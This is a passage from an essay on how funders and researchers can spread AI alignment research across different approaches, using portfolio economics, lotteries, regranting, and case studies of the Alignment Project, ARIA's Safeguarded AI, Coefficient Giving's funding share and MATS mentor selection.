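An alignment funder may have to keep supporting several approaches for years without learning which of them is right, because no trial can yet show whether an alignment method will work on a superhuman system. A vaccine trial, by contrast, usually shows within months whether people who received the vaccine had fewer infections than people who didn't. A government can then stop paying for the vaccines that failed and buy more of those that worked.

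Weak tests can also make a useless method look successful. Suppose 20 methods are all useless, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a flawed safety test. There is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and a developer may then rely on it. Backing more approaches raises the chance of finding a good method but also the chance of being fooled by a bad one. Funders should therefore spend some of their money on better tests, which make every other grant more useful.

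The probabilities are also harder to estimate. Ahuja and colleagues drew on historical success rates for vaccines, but nobody has a record of how often claims about superhuman AI turn out to be true. Their model mainly covers building factories during trials. They point out that it is harder to estimate costs and judge whom to fund for research than for capacity.

A funder can cover a team's costs in advance ("push" funding) or pay only for success ("pull" funding, such as a prize). Prizes are an expensive way to get long shots into a portfolio. Suppose two projects each cost 1 unit, and one has a 50% chance of success while the other has a 5% chance. A prize must be worth at least 2 units to attract the first team and 20 to attract the second. If the funder wants both and can't tell them apart, it has to offer 20 to each, and it should expect to pay 10 + 1 = 11 units. Covering both teams'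 costs in advance would take only 2.

Ahuja and colleagues recommend paying slightly less than the full cost in advance, so that teams with no realistic chance stay away, and adding a reward for success. They also note the classic argument for prizes, that funders often can't tell which research to back. But funders would need to recognise success to award a prize, and for the hardest alignment problems they can't do that either.

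### Why competition alone doesn't produce variety

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that researchers competing for credit will spread out too little across different approaches, so a funder may not be able to rely on competition to diversify their work.

In one example, a researcher has a 40% chance of solving a problem. A second researcher can either copy his approach, in which case they succeed or fail together and split the prize, or try an independent approach with a 20% chance of success.

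| The second researcher | Her expected share of the prize | His expected share | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies him | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Tries the independent approach | 16% | 36% | 52% |

The second researcher does better by copying the first, although the world does better if she doesn't. Taking an independent approach would give the first researcher more chances to win the prize alone, but she has no reason to count his gain. A funder could change her mind by offering a grant for the independent approach worth a little over 4% of the prize.

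In their main model, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that two equally able teams choose their projects at the same time, that only the better result has value to society, and that the winner collects all that value. They also assume that unusual projects cost more and that similar projects are more likely to succeed together. Their second version drops the winner-takes-all rule and assumes that each project either succeeds or fails, that unusual projects are less likely to succeed, and that succeeding alone brings a larger reward than succeeding together. In both versions, competitors choose projects that are too similar.

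The paper also finds that competitors often take too much risk. Suppose a rival's result will be anywhere between 4 and 5 in quality, with every value equally likely. A team that chooses a range of 3 to 6 instead of 4 to 5 has the same average, but it gains a chance of beating even the rival's best result. Dasgupta and Maskin show that, under fairly broad conditions, this leads competitors to take more risk than society should want. They prove this for independent projects, so it doesn't combine directly with the result on similarity. Still, a field full of long shots can easily have too little variety, because competition may encourage teams to take risks without encouraging them to take different ones.

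Later economists have qualified the result. *The road not taken* presents a model in which a market can produce too little variety, too much, or the right amount. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani (2021) found a related bias in the choice of problems rather than methods, in which competitors put too many resources into the areas with the highest returns and tackle good problems too soon. Altruistic researchers have these incentives only to the extent that their jobs and grants depend on personal success.

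### Lotteries and regranting

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, an early argument for diversification in this field, Krakovna (2017) proposed judging a line of research partly by whether it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. By that standard, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work was quite useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. Krakovna also listed assumptions that few people were working under, such as that general AI will consist of many separately trained parts. She suggested that funders might filter proposals for quality and then hold a lottery.

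Shahar Avin tested lotteries by adding a central funder to the kind of landscape simulation that Weisberg and Muldoon had used for mavericks and followers. In *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin found that funding with a random element did much better than peer review on large landscapes. The advantage depended on the landscape's size because reviewers judge proposals by what scientists already know, which is a poor guide when most of the territory is unexplored. Like the earlier result on mavericks, this result may not apply to approaches that need a team.

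A lottery can only choose from the proposals submitted. Suppose 100 proposals pass the filter, 80 of them on one popular approach, and the funder can afford 20. Reviewers who slightly prefer familiar work might pick 19 popular proposals and one unusual one. A lottery would pick 16 popular proposals and four unusual ones on average, which removes the reviewers' bias but reproduces the crowding among applicants. To choose the balance, the funder could sort the proposals by their main assumption and hold a separate draw in each group. Any lottery also ignores what reviewers know about the differences between proposals that pass the filter, so it makes most sense when they know little.

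In regranting, a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets each decide alone. If 10% of experts would support an unusual proposal, a committee that needs a majority will almost never fund it. But if ten independent regrantors all see the proposal, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. Bad proposals, including harmful ones, also become more likely to get funded this way, so regranting suits projects whose failure would cost only money.

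The safety organisation FAR.AI has used a related method. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considered only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate open applications. Open Philanthropy paid for the programme with a $12 million grant. Nomination is quick and uses knowledge that a central funder lacks, but experts mostly nominate people they have heard of. To add variety, a funder would have to choose nominators from different parts of the field.

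### Calls, incubators and large grants

Funders can also influence which projects people propose. In 2022 Open Philanthropy asked for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $16.6 million in resulting grants. The call fixed the paradigm before anyone applied. That was a good bet, given how AI has developed, but Open Philanthropy could not have added a second paradigm by choosing among the applicants with the whole portfolio in mind.

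Even a funder looking for neglected work tends to describe it in terms of what its staff know. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025. In its call for proposals, UK AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas that it thought the safety community underrated. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes questions for specialists in cryptography, computational complexity and game theory. But UK AISI also admitted that many of its alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate, because its own team had worked on those subjects.

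When nobody is ready to apply with a new agenda, a funder can try to help create one. In 2022 the AI company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month incubator meant to help a handful of newcomers develop alignment agendas unlike the existing ones. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, later wrote that it did more to bring people into the field than to produce new agendas, and Conjecture did not plan another cohort. One small cohort isn't enough to conclude that incubators fail. But if each participant has a 5% chance of developing a worthwhile new agenda, a cohort of five has only a 23% chance of producing any, so a funder who runs an incubator should plan several cohorts.

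Small grants have a similar weakness if an approach needs critical mass. Suppose an approach needs 40 researchers for three years, and each costs £150,000 a year including computing, for a total of £18 million. A £1 million grant pays for about two of them for three years, and if they make little progress, the funder learns almost nothing about whether the approach would have worked at full size. A funder with £18 million might do better to fund one neglected approach fully than to give £1 million to each of eighteen. If a few people are enough to make good progress on an approach, the eighteen grants are better. Funders could find out which is the case by asking applicants how much they could achieve with a quarter of the money and with four times as much.

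### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project's first round is the broadest recent attempt to widen the field. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding grew to £27 million as more governments, companies and charities joined. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winning projects come from eight countries and that £5.6 million of the money came from OpenAI.

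The projects use very different methods. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received support for Scientist AI, one of the two techniques that avoided most of the shared weaknesses in Dung and Mai's analysis. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study rules and incentives for AI systems after release. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford MS&E, describes a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system and a study of what data a system needs to reflect people's real preferences.

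These grants are much more varied than another 60 for interpretability would have been, but projects from different disciplines can still share an assumption. The economists' rules, the new training method and Scientist AI all depend on AI developers adopting the results.

The selection process was not designed to catch such overlaps. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five first-stage criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. The innovation criterion favours new ideas, but none of the five covers the assumptions a proposal shares with others in the pool. The reviewers may have considered these informally, and each funder in the coalition could apply its own criteria at the second stage. A funder could easily add a portfolio check by asking each of the 101 shortlisted teams to name the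 three assumptions about the world that its project most depends on.

The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million across 60 projects averages £450,000. At the invented cost used above, that pays for one researcher for three years, so the round is better suited to finding approaches worth expanding than to expanding them. In February 2026, UK AISI expected to open a second round that summer. By August, the institute was telling applicants on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. If no one continues the most promising small projects, much of what was learned from the first round will be wasted.

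### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, made a more concentrated bet by putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so persuade the world to release powerful systems only behind a "gatekeeper" that could verify what they did.

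Several of the plan's assumptions soon looked doubtful. Part of the money was for training specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools, but ordinary frontier models improved so quickly that this seemed unnecessary. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding. ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed.

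In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that ARIA moved the £18 million for specialised training into the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA had meanwhile cancelled a second phase of work on physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The programme now aims to help AI agents prove that software and other designs are correct, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

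ARIA's programme had a mild correlated failure. Separate teams were working on theory, training and applications, but under the original plan their work depended on several of the same claims about AI progress and politics, and ARIA had to revise most of the programme at once. The damage was limited because ARIA was willing to stop a strand before spending the money on it, and because the mathematical tools remained useful under the new assumptions. A funder making a concentrated bet can limit its losses by paying in stages and favouring work that would keep some of its value if the main assumption failed.

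The revision also changed the mix of approaches funded across the field. Verified software may make society harder to attack, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. That is valuable, but it is a different goal from getting developers to keep powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. A funder who had been relying on ARIA to cover the gatekeeper approach would now have to check whether it is still covered.

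### Coefficient Giving and the source of the money

Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put its spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million in 2024. The funder expanded in 2025 with a *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which listed 21 areas and for which it planned about $40 million in grants. The areas were far more varied than those in the 2022 call, though most still concerned deep learning systems.

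Coefficient Giving also looks for work that nobody has proposed. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, its staff write assessments of possible projects, interview outside experts, and pitch important neglected work to people who might do it. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious organisations for problems that "no one owns". It is too early to tell whether Project Tailwind will produce new approaches or more organisations working on familiar ones. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are large enough to support a substantial team. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, runs on a $36 million grant.

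Varied grants can still fail together if their money comes from one source. Stan reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic has since done so. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that several major safety funders, besides the companies' own employees, have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Claude for the chance of such a fall, and would have guessed higher.

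Another comment suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. Here the covariance argument is reassuring, since the money would disappear when it was least needed. But share prices could also collapse while the danger remained. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another developer's system. Teams on every approach could then lose their funding at once, and recovery would be hardest for a neglected approach with a single funder. Funders can reduce this risk by selling some of their AI shares early and paying for several years of a long project in advance.

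## Who should carry the burden of diversifying

Funders could set the balance among approaches and let each researcher do what she does best. Or researchers could look at what others are working on and move to neglected approaches themselves, even if that means giving up the project they find most promising. Which works better depends on what funders and researchers each know and control, and on who bears the loss when a neglected bet fails.

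### The case for funders

In finance, firms don't need to diversify for their shareholders, because shareholders can do it themselves. An investor who worries that falling oil prices will hurt her oil shares can also buy shares in an airline, which gains from cheaper fuel. The oil company doesn't need to buy an airline for her, and would probably run it badly. If alignment worked the same way, funders would spread their money across approaches and each researcher would concentrate on one.

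Researchers are more likely to succeed if they concentrate on one approach, because a new subject takes time to learn. Suppose a researcher has a 9% chance of success after three years on an approach but only a 3% chance after eighteen months, and all outcomes are independent. If two researchers each split three years evenly between the same two approaches, the chance of at least one success is 11.5%. If each takes a different approach, the chance is 17%, and the field still covers both.

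Two philosophers of science who reviewed simulations of scientific communities in 2023 also favoured giving this job to institutions. Many of the traits that keep a simulated community varied are ones nobody would want to encourage, such as stubbornness, bias towards one's own theory, or distrust of other groups. Their effects are also hard to control, since mild bias can keep a good theory alive while strong bias leaves a community permanently split. A funder can maintain variety without asking anyone to reason badly by putting most of its money into the leading theories and a smaller amount into the others, with long grants so that the same few laboratories can keep working on them.

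The philosophers saw limits to what funders can do. Businesses pay for 72% of American research and development, so public funders can coordinate only part of it. Experts may also disagree about which theories are promising, and then a funder doesn't know what balance to aim for.

### The case for individuals

Unlike a shareholder, who picks from existing firms and can sell her shares in seconds, an alignment funder can only pay for work that someone is willing and able to do, and much of the relevant knowledge is in researchers' heads.

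Suppose ten researchers are split equally between two approaches. Five have a 10% chance of success on the first approach and a 2% chance on the second, and the other five have the reverse. If a funder who can't tell them apart assigns them at random, the chance of at least one success is 46%. If each researcher instead chooses the approach they are more likely to succeed at, the chance is 65%, with five researchers still on each approach.

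Researchers also learn about problems early. Someone who has spent two years on a method may privately doubt it long before she has a result to publish, and she can switch to another. Simple rules for individual researchers can also help a group diversify. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, where nobody directed the groups, those whose members copied a randomly chosen better solution could outperform those whose members always copied the best one.

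The other argument for having individuals diversify is that a few funders may share one outlook. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that when one funder dominates a field, its blind spots become the field's. Lewars has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If this is common, the funder is choosing among proposals that people have already tailored to its preferences, so it sees less of the field than it appears to.

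Lewars would rather have two funders of Coefficient Giving's size than one twice as big. How much the second would help depends on whom it hired. Suppose one funder would reject a good but unusual proposal 80% of the time. Two funders with independent judgement would both reject it 64% of the time. If the second adopted the first one's view in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, both would reject it 72% of the time. Lewars accepts that new foundations might recruit from the same small pool, and that having more funders gives a harmful project more chances to find a backer. Lewars advises donors and manages a fund, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

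### How concentrated the money is

The most complete current list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, is itself on the list and seeks donations.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
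| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed funding in 2025 and is expected to supply about 54% in 2026. By a standard measure of concentration, the listed funding was as concentrated in 2025 as if it had come from fewer than two equal funders, and the expected equivalent for 2026 is about three.

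These shares are rough. Longview's figure for 2026 was a target on a page it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published the AI safety grants it said it was finalising in June. Some money is counted twice because funders give through each other. The list leaves out governments and AI companies' own spending, and it includes policy, security and training. Nobody publishes Coefficient Giving's share of funding for alignment research alone, which is the figure that matters most here.

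Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

There are also fewer independent sources of money than the funders' separate names suggest. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's funds. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he backs Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. If he lost interest in AI safety or lost much of his wealth, all three would have less money to give.

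Still, one donor's money can pass through several people's judgement. Twelve part-time recommenders advised on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, including Richard Ngo, who wanted more work aimed at a scientific understanding of intelligence. Within Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, which makes it easier for a grantmaker to back something that colleagues doubt. So the evidence that the field depends on one donor's money is stronger than the evidence that its grantmakers share one outlook. But Coefficient Giving's staff control more than twenty times the $45 million that Lightcone Commons expects to give in its first round.

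### What Anthropic's flotation may change

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which could make these sums look small. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the 23 November share price. About half is a company fund holding 5% of the shares, and the rest is shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching contributions. If 1% of the total went to AI safety, that would be about $1.4 billion, or three quarters of what all the listed funders expect to give in 2026.

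Anthropic's seven founders have separately said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

Little of this money can arrive soon. The company fund has no timetable for making grants, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share, and the donors' priorities are still uncertain, so nobody yet knows how much will reach alignment research.

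More donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but they might not bring more points of view. Donors with little time may ask Coefficient Giving where to give, and it is expanding its advisory service for them. People who made their money at one AI company may also find that company's approach to safety especially convincing. In an online discussion of the pledges, one commenter predicted a significant bias in Anthropic's favour. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, so it would be a useful but small counterweight.

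### Research that grantmakers don't pay for

Even a balanced set of grants would leave much of the field unaffected, because AI companies pay for their own alignment research. How much depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. Of the 620 active people on the September 2025 list of technical safety staff, 90 (about 15%) work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. If those 90 are replaced with Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 people in iterative alignment, the companies' share rises to about half. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's review but has no obvious reason to want a high estimate.

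These teams are small compared with the companies they work for. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large developers. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Coefficient Giving dominates alignment philanthropy but is far from controlling alignment research. In the 2026 count of machine-learning papers, 120 safety papers credited it under its former name, Open Philanthropy, while only 10 credited the next philanthropic funder. But those 120 were about 5% of the safety papers, and only about a quarter of all the safety papers had a confirmed link to any safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. The compilers may have missed some acknowledgements. Their own grant came from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation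 that Coefficient Giving supports.

Inside a company, research leaders are the closest thing to a funder with a portfolio. They can see unpublished work and reassign people quickly, but they also have a product to release, which gives them a reason to prefer methods that help with the next model. Individual employees may have more freedom to choose their work than one would expect from an organisation chart. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

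An outside funder can influence staff at frontier companies mainly by hiring them away. Coefficient Giving says many of them could have more impact by starting their own projects. Their leaving may add variety outside the companies but reduce it inside, if those most willing to leave are the ones who doubt their employer's approach.

### Whether omission is now the main error

A 2026 essay argues that as money becomes abundant, the main danger for funders shifts from spending it on the wrong projects to failing to fund good work because it doesn't fit the usual way of judging proposals. Funders have to justify a grant when they make it, so they prefer proposals that are clearly specified and easy to compare. Each rejection may be reasonable, but together the rejections can exclude a whole kind of research. The essay recommends small grants to unfamiliar approaches, with a review after six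 to twelve months and more money for those that show unexpected value.

It would be hard to measure how much good work funders leave out. Even Arb Research, which tried to include early-stage work, says it mostly captured research that people can already write papers about. Money is also limited in some places. Manifund describes a $1 million round in 2026 that funded 33 of 581 proposals, although reviewers had endorsed 91. At least 58 endorsed proposals got nothing from that round for lack of money, since reviewers had understood them well enough to approve them.

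Under the essay's advice, weak work can also pass as diversity, because a project whose value "only emerges later" can never fail its first review. One of the essay's own examples avoids this problem. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Nobody could have predicted the resulting principles, but people could compare the model trained on them with one trained on principles written by experts. The model trained on the public's principles was about as capable and less biased. The essay also makes the unusual suggestion of mindfulness training for safety researchers, but researchers who got better at solving problems within the same approaches would still fail if the assumption behind those approaches were false.

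A funder can tell these cases apart by asking which widely shared assumption the project doesn't need, and what result would persuade its researchers to stop. Researchers doing theoretical work about superhuman systems may have no experiment to propose, but they can still name a theorem they expect to prove or a counterexample that would refute the idea.

Funding a project also uses people's time as well as money. Suppose reviewers can't tell 100 unusual proposals apart, and four of them will each do 50 units of good. If each project costs an amount of money that could have done 1 unit of good, funding them all gains 200 units and gives up 100. If each project also occupies a team that would otherwise have done 2 units of good, funding them all gives up 300 units, and the funder should decline. Coefficient Giving says that its staff time is its main constraint, and that there are more promising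 projects than people to work on them. If that's right, missing a good project deserves more attention than it used to, but funding a bad one still wastes people's scarce time.

### Training programmes

People who haven't yet specialised can most easily take up a neglected approach, because they have no expertise to abandon. Training programmes therefore have unusual influence over how the field divides its effort among approaches. In its account of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS says that a mentor's value depends on which other mentors it has already chosen, and that it aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets". It worried about accidentally steering the whole field, because it was training about 60 people and estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers.

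Interpretability featured in 52% of that cohort's final presentations, and MATS planned to reduce its dominance. For the following winter, twelve advisors rated 87 mentor applicants. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7 out of 10, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. Interpretability researchers made up 28% of applicants but 18% of accepted mentors.

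The effect on newcomers was weaker, because MATS gave interpretability mentors more scholars each. Interpretability mentors received 23% of the scholars, while those working on theories of agents, including agent foundations, made up 16% of mentors and received 13% of scholars. Six of the twelve advisors worked on interpretability and one on agent foundations, although MATS paid special attention to specialists' ratings when it chose mentors for neglected areas. One commenter said that outsiders could check little from such summary figures, and MATS later named ten of the advisors.

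MATS also depends on funders, who have included Open Philanthropy. It has said that the number of places it can offer depends partly on their enthusiasm for its mentors. A training programme may therefore not be able to make up for a funder's dislike of an approach.

These choices have lasting effects. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. According to its *Summer 2026* page, its latest programme was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The programme's partners ranged from Anthropic's alignment team to ARC and LawZero, so fellows had alternatives to the most popular approaches.

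### Who should insure the researcher

A researcher who takes a neglected bet shares the benefit with everyone but bears much of the burden herself. She has fewer colleagues to recommend her, and if the approach fails, her skills may be of little use elsewhere. Companies face a similar problem with managers, who can't spread their careers across several firms as shareholders spread their money. A manager who would lose her job over a failed venture will avoid ventures her shareholders want her to try, so they have a reason to protect her from some of the consequences of failure.

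The philosophers who reviewed the simulations recommend compensating researchers who explore less promising theories, because it is fair and because more people would then explore them. Otherwise, the field has to rely on researchers' willingness to make sacrifices. When MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have needed, 35% said they would have come for nothing, but MATS points out that the survey couldn't include anyone whom the real stipend had deterred. Relying on sacrifice will fill neglected approaches with people who have savings and lose others who might have been better at the work.

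Suppose a neglected bet adds a 40% chance that a researcher will need a year to retrain, which would cost her $100,000. A funder could add $40,000 to her grant, or promise to pay for the year if she needs it. Both cost the funder $40,000 on average, but she should prefer the promise because it removes the risk of a year without income. A large funder can bear that risk easily. With fifty such promises, it would expect about twenty claims, and usually between 13 and 27, provided the projects depend on different assumptions. If all the projects depended on the same assumption, nearly all fifty researchers could claim at once. This insurance is therefore cheapest to provide for a varied set of neglected bets.

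Support for neglected projects should cover honest failure without rewarding failure itself. A funder could require the researcher to meet agreed milestones and publish an account of what went wrong, which would also help others avoid the same mistake. Without such conditions, people might call weak projects neglected to qualify, or carry on with hopeless ones.

Some existing career-transition grants come close to what a researcher leaving a failed approach needs. Manifund lists grants of up to $200,000 from BlueDot Impact, for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and up to $500,000 from Halcyon Futures. Researchers need to know about such help before they start on an approach that might fail. Employers can also provide it by hiring people for long terms, as universities do with tenured professors, and moving them to another team when an approach fails.

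Funders that can spread the risk and that act for the people who benefit should pay for diversifying. The best candidates are governments and the largest philanthropic funders. A funder whose wealth is mostly in AI shares should set aside the money for this in advance.

### Matching the burden to the circumstances

No single party can diversify the whole field's research, because about half of the researchers may work for companies and no grantmaker can know every researcher's skills and doubts. Who carries the main responsibility should depend on the circumstances.

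| Circumstances | Who should do most to diversify |
|---|---|
| A few funders pay for most of the work and receive varied proposals | Funders, while researchers choose by skill |
| Many funders each see a small part of the field | Researchers, using what the funders publish about their grants |
| Companies employ most of the people | Research leaders, and employees when they change teams or jobs |
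| Nobody is proposing work on a neglected assumption | Researchers with relevant ideas, with paid time to develop them |
| An approach needs many people before it makes progress | Funders or employers, who can move a whole team |
| Newcomers can't yet judge the approaches | Training programmes, through their choice of mentors |

Several of these can be true at once. Grant-funded alignment research is closest to the top row, so a researcher who depends on grants can reasonably give more weight to her own skills if her funder considers the rest of its portfolio. She should ask whether it does. A researcher at an AI company has no such funder, so she should herself consider crowding.

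When funders and researchers share responsibility for diversifying, each may leave it to the other. In Kitcher's example of 100 chemists, moving the first ten to the neglected method raises the field's chance of success from 60% to 86%. If a funder arranges that move and ten more chemists switch without knowing about it, the chance rises to 89%. The chance stays at 60% if each side waits for the other. Duplicated moves could do harm if an approach needs most of the field to succeed, so in that case researchers should find out what funders are planning before they move.
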